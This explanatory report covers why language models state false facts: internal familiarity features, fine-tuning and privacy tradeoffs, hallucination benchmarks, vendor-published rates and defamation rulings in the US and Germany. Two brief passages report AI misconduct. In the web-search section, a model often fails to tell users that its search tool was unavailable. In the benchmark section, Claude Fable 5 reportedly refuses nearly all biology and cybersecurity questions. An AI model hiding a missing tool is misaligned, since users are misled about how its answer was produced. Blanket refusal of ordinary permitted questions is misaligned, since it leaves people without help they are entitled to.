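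That state is a long list of numbers that mean little individually. Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns correspond to a recognisable concept. Across all four subjects, one pattern was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

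To check that the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them while the chat version of the model responded to questions. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smallest model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and it also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing the pattern from the model sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to describe.

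The patterns seem to work through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. Later parts of the network normally attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and the "unknown" pattern reduced this attention. Ferrando and colleagues had found the patterns in the base model, but the same patterns also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that post-training connected refusals to an existing signal of familiarity and did not have to create one.

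These results need caution because the artificial signals were about twice as strong as the model's entire internal state at that point. They show what the patterns can do, but not how much they normally contribute. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1. The names were also sorted only roughly, since a model can guess a fact about a name that was rare in its training data.

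A model can also recognise a name without knowing the particular fact that someone asks about. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline to answer by default when it acts as an assistant, and signals for familiar names suppress this default. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write, but it declined when asked about a less famous researcher. Suppressing the default in this way can make the model more likely to invent a story about a moderately known person than about an unknown one.

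*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the known and unknown patterns as the core of a method for making a model forget chosen subjects. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a detector of false answers and compared false and factual answers from the larger Gemma 2 model. The difference was negligible in the early layers and greatest in the late ones, and a small number of patterns accounted for most of it. Ferrando and colleagues had found that familiarity was clearest in the middle layers. The two results are compatible if the model registers an unfamiliar name first and forms a false answer later, but Chen and colleagues did not test name recognition.

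### Teaching a model new facts

Organisations often consider fine-tuning a model on their own documents so that it can handle their subject matter, but learning new facts can impair its recall of old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave the first careful demonstration of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2. They asked the base model thousands of factual questions, each many times, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

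The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, their accuracy on other questions fell in proportion. The harm therefore depended on how long training lasted. The table shows results for the copy trained only on unknown facts, tested on questions outside its training set.

| | Training stopped at its best point | After 50 passes through the data |
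|---|---|---|
| All test questions | 37.5% right | 25.8% right |
| Questions the base model had answered reliably | 95.6% right | 55.8% right |

Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown facts from the training set. The best training set was made up of facts that the base model got right only some of the time. It gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, against 40.5% for facts the model always got right.

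In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models and looked for the cause. They use "hallucination" only for a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. When they trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed high when they left out the unknown facts.

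Fine-tuning on unknown facts might harm a model's recall of real facts in three ways: it might teach a general habit of guessing, it might use up limited storage space, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To tell these apart, the researchers taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If guessing or lack of space were the cause, both kinds of name should do about the same harm. But a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by 4 points at most. Names that mixed real pieces with random ones fell in between, and they did more harm the more closely the model's internal state for them resembled its state for real cities.

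The result is a concern for medicine, where related drugs are deliberately given similar names. Kaplan and colleagues did not test drug names, but if interference works for drugs as it does for cities, teaching a model about a new blood pressure drug ending in "-pril" could disturb what it has stored about the older ones.

Two remedies reduced the loss of old facts. In self-distillation, the developer keeps a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalises the model whenever its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention parts of the network also preserved the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones, so this method suits developers who want to teach only a task or a format. On 15,000 ordinary instructions of the kind used to train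 assistants, the loss from the peak was 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

Interference may not be the only cause. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can teach a model to guess. They broke the answers in a set of training conversations into single claims, tested whether the base model could recall each one, and rewrote the answers to leave out the claims it could not recall. They then had the fine-tuned models write biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in the biographies after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.2% after fine-tuning on the rewritten answers.

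Much of this improvement came from the model making fewer claims. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, and supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Most of the refusals were appropriate, because they concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made false claims. But on a separate test with answerable and unanswerable questions, the new model also refused more questions that it should have answered.

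A controlled version of the experiment held the number of training conversations and refusals constant and varied only the share of known claims among the factual conversations. The share of supported claims in the biographies was 39.1% when none of the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were known, and 51.8% when all were known. Removing half of the unfamiliar material therefore made almost no difference, although one small model and one dataset are not enough to establish a threshold.

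Both explanations could be right, because Becker and colleagues tested models on people they may never have encoded, while Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model had answered reliably. Fine-tuning could damage some stored facts and also discourage refusals about facts that were never stored. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) may be linked to the work on familiar names. It found that learning new facts weakens a model's attention to the key names in a question, and that bringing back a few known facts late in training restores it. Damage was also greater when everything the model learned about one type of fact was new, even if new facts were a small part of the whole set. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on general medical text plus its own unfamiliar local codes might have this problem.

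### Protecting records at the cost of accuracy

A model fine-tuned on patients' records can later reproduce parts of them. Removing names offers weak protection, because other details may identify a patient. Differential privacy offers stronger protection. During training, the developer limits how much any one example can change the model's parameters and adds random noise to each change. This guarantees that the model would have come out nearly the same without any given record.

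A number called epsilon (ε) sets how much one record can affect the outcome of training. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. This factor is about 7 when ε = 2 and about 3,000 when ε = 8. These are worst-case limits, and the actual protection is often better. A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee but requires more noise.

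*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested how differential privacy affects factual accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, with and without differential privacy on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 355 articles on AI and science created after GPT-J's original training data ended in 2020. The models then wrote articles on those 355 subjects from the titles alone, and an automated checker split each one into single claims and compared them with the real article. The researchers also compared VaultGemma, a Google model trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining, with ordinary models of similar size. The figures are the average percentage of claims the checker found to be supported.

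| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J, private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J, private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ordinary pretraining | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| VaultGemma 1B, private pretraining, ε = 2 | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, ordinary pretraining, from 2019 | 27.7 | 39.1 |

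The differences for GPT-J are small, but so was the benefit of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score by 4 to 5 points, and private fine-tuning kept less than two fifths of that gain, or none at ε = 8 on the AI articles. The drops were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on the AI articles. Private pretraining reduced performance far more. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which came out before any of the articles existed.

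Because an automated checker can make mistakes, Ramesh and colleagues also had five graduate students rate a sample of the AI articles. Among the articles with higher automatic scores, the students rated the ordinary model's claims 0.54 on average for support in the source, and the private model's claims 0.32. They also found that the private model's claims were true less often.

The privately trained models made false statements about facts they had failed to learn, rather than simply leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues found that privacy noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, some of them wrong. They also reran the bigram experiment of Miao and Kearns with invented facts about people, food and places. Repeating selected facts lowered hallucination modestly and unevenly, whereas privacy noise raised it steadily because the noise also gave probability to combinations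 that never occurred in the training data.

Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact must recur before a model learns it, which matters to anyone with patient data. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y". Without differential privacy, one appearance per pass was enough. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts even with 60 appearances per pass. They tested only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds are rough.

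Differential privacy is meant to stop a model from learning that a particular patient has diabetes, but the noise it adds cannot distinguish that fact from a rare drug reaction that appears in a dozen patients' notes and that a hospital would want the model to learn. None of these experiments used patient records or tested classification. A coding tool might do better on common diagnoses than the Wikipedia results suggest, since thousands of notes would illustrate each one. It would probably do worst on rare diagnoses, and a developer could easily miss this because privately trained models are usually checked by how well they predict new text. On the science articles, the private version of GPT-J often did better on that measure than the ordinary version, even though more of what it wrote was false.

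## Benchmark tests of statements about people, places and general facts

Someone choosing a model needs to know how often it makes false statements. Benchmarks estimate this, but the measured error rate depends heavily on which questions the testers chose and how they score questions the model declines to answer.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. It penalises wrong answers, and its published figures show what models do when they lack a fact. The first version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a language-model agent generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

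Automatic generation makes it practical to build a large test, but some of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer attached. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised such questions for version 1.1, which it introduced in October 2026. It also added new questions and removed those that it had published or that models already answered mostly correctly. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools such as web search.

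Each reply counts as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three figures:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right, so two models that give the same number of wrong answers can have different rates. Suppose two models each answer 10 of 100 questions wrong. One gets 80 right and declines 10, so its hallucination rate is 10/20, or 50%. The other gets 50 right and declines 40, so its rate is 10/50, or 20%.

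### Accurate models with high hallucination rates

In late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between them, 12 points, is the share of questions it got wrong. It failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. (Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

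Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 4%. It therefore got at most about 4% of all questions wrong, whatever its accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54 for the high setting, so the model got 4 to 5% of all questions wrong at that setting.

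The table adds two more models. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply an accuracy of about 65%. The last column gives the share of answers that are wrong, excluding partial answers and refusals.

| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
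| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

The last column is the most useful for somebody reading an answer. Fable's hallucination rate is 57%, but only about one in eight of its definite answers was wrong. Opus has a lower hallucination rate than Fable, but its definite answers are less trustworthy because it got fewer questions right and more wrong.

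A model that stores few facts can also get a low hallucination rate if it often declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, in another small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

More reasoning does not necessarily lower the rate. Carbon's rate rose from 4% to 11% between the medium and high reasoning settings, probably because it attempted questions it would otherwise have declined.

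### Choosing a penalty for wrong answers

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which suits users who want an answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. For more cautious users, Kalai and colleagues proposed penalties of 3 points for a 75% confidence threshold and 9 points for 90%. Rescoring the same replies with these penalties changes the order of the models.

| Model | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
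|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | about 45 | about 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 42 | about 30 |

The models might have declined to answer more often if they had been told about the larger penalties. But the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did not adjust nearly enough, so the order would probably still change.

Artificial Analysis also uses the results in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy counts for up to 10 of the index's 100 points, and avoiding hallucination for up to 5. Fable and Carbon each get roughly 10 of these 15 points, although Fable's net score is 13 higher. A model that declined every question would still get the 5 points for avoiding hallucination.

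AA-Omniscience tests recall, not classification, but a hospital faces a similar choice when picking a coding tool. If these results carried over to 1,000 clinical notes, a tool like Fable would assign wrong codes to about 120 and leave about 90 for staff to code. A tool like Argon would assign wrong codes to about 20 and leave about 500 for staff. Which is better depends on how many staff the hospital has and how serious a wrong code is.

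### How far to trust the figures

With 3,000 questions and one attempt at each, chance alone could move Fable's accuracy by about 1.5 points either way. Mistakes in the answer key matter more for the cautious models. Argon, for example, was marked wrong on only about 60 questions. If the key were wrong on 30 questions that Argon answered correctly, half of its recorded errors would be correct answers.

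Developers might also have trained models on the benchmark's published questions. To check, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and scores on the public questions were 0.2 points lower on average, so there is little sign that models had learned the public answers.

When Fable refuses a question, another Claude model may answer it, and the tester counts that answer in Fable's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened to an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, on about 8% of Intelligence Index tasks, most of them science questions. Another testing company, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. A developer who picks Fable for a health tool because of its score may therefore get some answers from a different model.

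The questions are also hard by design, so Fable's 12% is not its error rate in ordinary conversation. Removing questions that most models get right makes every model look worse. It also makes results harder to compare over time, although progress has been large enough to be clear anyway. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the first version, reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero.

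On that first version, Claude Fable 5.1 later reached an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, so it got 24% of the questions wrong. Fable 5.2 got half that share wrong on version 1.1, on which most models score lower. The corrected answer key may explain some of the drop in wrong answers, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

Google's models show that a developer can also make a leading model much more cautious. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the Intelligence Index partly to its lower hallucination rate. That fits the argument that marking influences what developers build, but Google may have had other reasons to reduce guessing.

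From the published results, a developer can see which models do relatively well on health questions, but not how often any of them is wrong. In November 2025 xAI's Grok 4 did best on health, while Claude 4.1 Opus led overall, and no model led in every domain. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis shows the results in each domain on a colour scale from the worst model to the best.

### Questions about people

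AA-Omniscience has no separate category for people. The best-known test of biographies is an older one, *FActScore*. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and two other systems write short biographies. They split each biography into single claims and had people check these against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims. The share fell from about 80% for the best-known people to about 16% for the most obscure.

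This method checks only the claims a model makes, so a biography with only two claims, both supported, would score 100% however much it left out. An unsupported claim is not always false, because Wikipedia may not mention it, especially if the person is obscure. Some of the fall from 80% to 16% could therefore come from less detailed articles rather than false claims.

OpenAI used to publish results on PersonQA, its own set of questions about public figures. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 33%, while its predecessor, o1, answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones. Comparing the two models on accuracy alone would miss that o3 hallucinated about twice as often.

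All of these models are now old, and newer ones store far more facts, but prominence still matters. In Wikipedia experiments by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts was about 21 points lower for the least-read articles than for the most-read. That gap is much smaller than the one in 2023, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2023 study checked every statement a model included in its text, while Calderon and colleagues asked about particular facts.

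None of these tests covers private citizens such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. Testers rarely ask about such people because checking the answers would require collecting private details.

Benchmark tests could avoid this problem by including questions about invented people, which a model should always decline to answer. Results would probably vary widely between models, as they did for little-known people in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. Averaging over all models would hide that variation, and so would testing only on celebrities.

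### Questions about places

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), the best-known comparison for places, is also a few years old. It tested about 20 language models on national statistics from the World Bank. Error rates were about 1.5 times higher for countries in sub-Saharan Africa than for those in North America.

The World Bank publishes the same kinds of figures for both regions, so the gap probably doesn't come from missing data. A likelier cause is that English-language newspapers, textbooks and websites mention the population of the United States far more often than that of Chad, and models recall a fact better when many texts repeat it. Today's models may well have narrowed the gap, as they have for obscure people, but AA-Omniscience doesn't break its results down by country, so it can't show whether they have. The Intelligence Index, which includes AA-Omniscience, is also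 mainly in English, so its scores are a poor guide to how a model answers a question about Chad in French or Arabic.

National statistics are also easier for models than the local facts that patients ask about. A clinic's address or opening hours may appear on only one or two web pages, and they change with little notice. The singleton theorem applies to such facts, and a model without search would often have to guess or give outdated details. WorldBench did not test local facts. A clinic whose message tool also tells patients where to go should take addresses from its own directory.

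### What OpenAI publishes about its own models

Laboratories also publish hallucination figures for their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model in September 2026, tests for hallucinations using ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and no longer relies on PersonQA in that section. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations, had the new model answer, and measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the rates don't represent ordinary use.

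By both measures, Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model because the errors users had flagged were made by earlier models. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, but on different questions, a test that keeps only the questions the first got wrong will make the second look far better, although both make the same number of errors overall. The test also misses errors that users didn't notice, which may be the most convincing ones.

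OpenAI's announcement of Astra gave a single hallucination rate for each model, and those rates changed twice in about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* in Fortune, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. In the early afternoon of 3 September, the page gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A copy from 5:20 that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%. By the evening of 4 September, the figures were back at 4.2% and 12.2%. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the temporary ones.

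An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Variation of a few points would be about as large as Astra's whole rate. But both rates fell by similar amounts and then returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like a switch between two ways of running or marking the test than random variation.

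Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the margin of error. A measured rate of 4.2% would have a margin of about ±1.8 points with 500 items and about ±0.6 points with 5,000. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI was less surprised by the changes, since test settings often shift in the last days before a launch, but he wanted companies to report what they had changed.

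OpenAI's internal test produced the 4.2% figure, whereas Artificial Analysis measured a 50% hallucination rate for Astra at its maximum setting on AA-Omniscience v1.1. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Artificial Analysis used hard questions, allowed no search and calculated the rate only from the questions that Astra failed to answer correctly. A hospital that compared one supplier's 4% with another's 50% without checking the definitions could easily choose the worse model.

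### What web search changes

Many factual benchmarks test models without search, whereas ChatGPT now has it by default. Search can make a very large difference for obscure facts that are on the web. *New tools for building agents* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a version of GPT-4o with search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 38% for GPT-4o alone. This improvement is close to a best case, because SimpleQA consists of questions whose answers could be supported with web pages.

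Longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. In the 2023 biography test, Min and colleagues included Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web before it answers. Wikipedia supported 71% of Perplexity's claims and 58% of ChatGPT's, so search helped, but more than a quarter of Perplexity's claims still lacked support.

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that has never encountered the standard might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. A model could make the same mistake with an abbreviation in a clinical note. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and a search for the wrong one would return accurate pages about a disease the patient doesn't have.

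Search can also fail without the user knowing. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such omissions, so ChatGPT users should encounter the problem less often. A company that builds a health tool directly on the model would have to write its own instructions.

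Such a company may also turn search off, since a search query could send a patient's details to an outside service. The model would then depend on its training and the documents the company supplies, so a test without search, such as AA-Omniscience, is a better guide than the error rate of a chat assistant that can search.

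## Court cases and complaints over false statements about real people

Benchmarks leave out private citizens, so most of the evidence about false statements that harm them comes from people who complained. A court file covers one unusual case. It can show in detail what a model generated, who read it and what happened next, but it can't be used to work out an error rate, because nobody counted the correct answers or the false ones that the person concerned never heard about. People are also more likely to sue if they have money, a public reputation and a screenshot of the false statement, and many files contain allegations that no court has tested.

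### Why Walters lost against OpenAI

The radio host Mark Walters's defamation lawsuit against OpenAI depended on how one reader, the journalist Frederick Riehl, took ChatGPT's false claim that Walters had embezzled money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Riehl was unusually hard to deceive. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that he sat on the foundation's board and that Walters was one of its spokesmen. Riehl had been asking ChatGPT about a separate lawsuit, and he knew that his version's cutoff date came before it. He also knew that language models hallucinate and had seen OpenAI's warnings. As OpenAI pointed out, he had the real legal complaint as well. Within 90 minutes he knew the story was false.

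In January 2024 the Georgia court refused to dismiss the case, which then went through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three independent reasons for her ruling.

The court's first reason was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate, but he had no evidence that anyone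 at the company could have known this particular output would probably be false. The third reason was that he could not recover damages.

OpenAI's warnings helped it on both meaning and fault, but they were not the only evidence. The ruling concerned a reader "in Riehl's position", who had the legal complaint to hand and a connection to the foundation. A stranger with neither who asked ChatGPT about Walters might reasonably have believed the answer. The ruling does not settle that situation, although a plaintiff would still have to prove fault and damages.

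### Starbuck's claims against Google

The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Starbuck (2025) accuses the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. The suit covers 22 statements that he attributes to Google's AI products between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations that he raped a minor, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, lied about military service and shot a man in the leg. Four of the statements place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He also alleges that the products invented sources. Google does not argue that any of the statements is true.

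On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware court must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win. Google had argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged that anyone else received the statements, that Google was at fault, or that he had suffered damage. The judge found his allegations sufficient on all three points.

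Some of those allegations are weak as evidence. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he could not claim the AI habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its statements. Adams kept both allegations because they might be true. But a chatbot doesn't normally have access to other users' conversations, and next-word prediction would produce a precise, plausible number if someone asked for one. Google's records could settle the matter in discovery. Starbuck also describes two people who approached him in 2025 after seeing such statements, and he will probably have to identify them.

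His evidence that he warned Google is more substantial. Because he is a public figure, he must show "actual malice", which in American law means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He complained publicly in December 2023 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and corresponded with a Google employee. He also wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. Walters had no comparable evidence. However, the court has not seen those letters, and a company can't predict its model's next false statement from a letter about an earlier one. The Capitol claim, which recurred over twelve days, fits Starbuck's argument better than the shooting claim, which appears once.

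Judge Adams did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can. He also did not decide what legal weight Google's warnings carry, because the court had no evidence of which warnings appeared to which users. The opinion treats Bard's statements as background to the 22 later statements, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the ruling as exposing Google to liability for the Bard statements. The case can now proceed to discovery, and Starbuck must eventually prove by clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google acted with actual malice.

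### German rulings on whose statement an AI answer is

German courts went further in May 2026. One case began when someone typed the name of a Munich publishing house into Google, and autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, then began with "Yes". It said the publisher was known for dubious practices and lured customers into unwanted subscriptions, and it advised readers not to pay unjustified bills.

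Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that a search engine need act only once someone reports an obvious violation. The regional court, LG München I (2026), disagreed and treated the overview as Google's own statement. The overview had its own wording and structure, gave advice, and connected the publisher to other companies, although none of the linked pages did so. Google could have found the error by comparing the text with those pages. The court also reasoned that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection, because the publisher could not sue the linked websites over something they had never published.

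Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that the ruling is an interim injunction, so it forbids Google to repeat the statements but awards no damages. The court also rejected part of the publisher's request. Google told Xpert.Digital that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

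Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case about AI Overviews that named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reports that the overviews largely matched the search results and that every statement linked to one of those results. The court held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. The decisions do not conflict, because trademark law and the law on reputation involve different legal questions. Together they suggest that an operator takes on more responsibility the more an answer departs from its sources.

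The other ruling from May concerns health more directly. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on a German cosmetic clinic's website whether the clinic's two directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and answered two further questions by calling them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that don't exist in Germany. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the website had never claimed that they had.

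A consumer association sued the clinic under unfair competition law, and the higher regional court, OLG Hamm, ruled for the association on 12 May 2026. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human decision lay behind its answers. The judges replied that the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. As proof, they cited the changes the clinic made after the complaint. It had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word for "specialist" and added a filter that removed the word from replies. Since these changes were easy to make, the court thought the clinic should have made them before launch, especially as health care calls for strict standards. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026, and an appeal to Germany's Federal Court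 of Justice was allowed.

The Munich court gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because the criticism of the publisher came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's beliefs.

### Warnings and the duty to check

Companies also argue that users know AI makes mistakes and should check what they read. In Munich, Google's lawyers pointed to the links beside the overview. The court accepted that users could follow them but held that the chance to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the headline. The overview could be understood on its own and gave no indication that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

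The clinic in Hamm similarly argued that readers would fact-check a chatbot and look at the doctors' profiles. The court found no general experience to support this. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected patients to distrust it. The judges cited no study for this view. In the American survey by Kelley and colleagues, most respondents knew that AI makes mistakes and said they check at least sometimes. This partly supports the companies, although readers who know that AI makes mistakes can't tell from that alone which sentence is wrong.

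The American and German results can be reconciled because the courts considered different readers and the claimants sought different remedies. The Georgia court examined one reader, who had seen the warnings and doubted the answer, whereas the German courts considered what an ordinary member of the public would understand. Walters sought damages and had to prove fault, while the German claimants sought to stop the statements, which does not require fault under German law. A general warning therefore helps a company most when a plaintiff seeks damages over an answer that a sceptical reader received. It helps much less when a court is deciding whether the company must prevent the statement from being repeated.

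### How true facts about two people become one false account

The first source listed in the Munich overview was a law firm's article warning about a different company, and the overview attributed that company's reported practices to the publisher. A later version included a warning not to confuse the two, according to an English translation of the LG München I judgment.

Individuals have reported that AI systems wrongly described them as criminals. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing an AI Overview that called him a sex offender. CKOM reported that the First Nation later apologised to him publicly. MacIsaac sued Google for 1.5 million dollars. According to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, he alleged that the overview had confused him with someone who shared his surname. 105.9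 The Region (2026) reported that he ended the suit with a notice on 29 July 2026, so no court ruled on the claim. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a court reporter whom ChatGPT presented as a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he had covered.

Such a merger has two likely causes. A system with search may retrieve pages about two people who share a name. The pages rarely state that they concern different people, so the model writes one continuous account, using "he" for both men. Without search, the confusion can arise in the model's parameters. A reporter's name appears beside words like "murder" and "sentenced" in hundreds of articles, and a model trained to predict the next word can learn to associate them without learning who did what.

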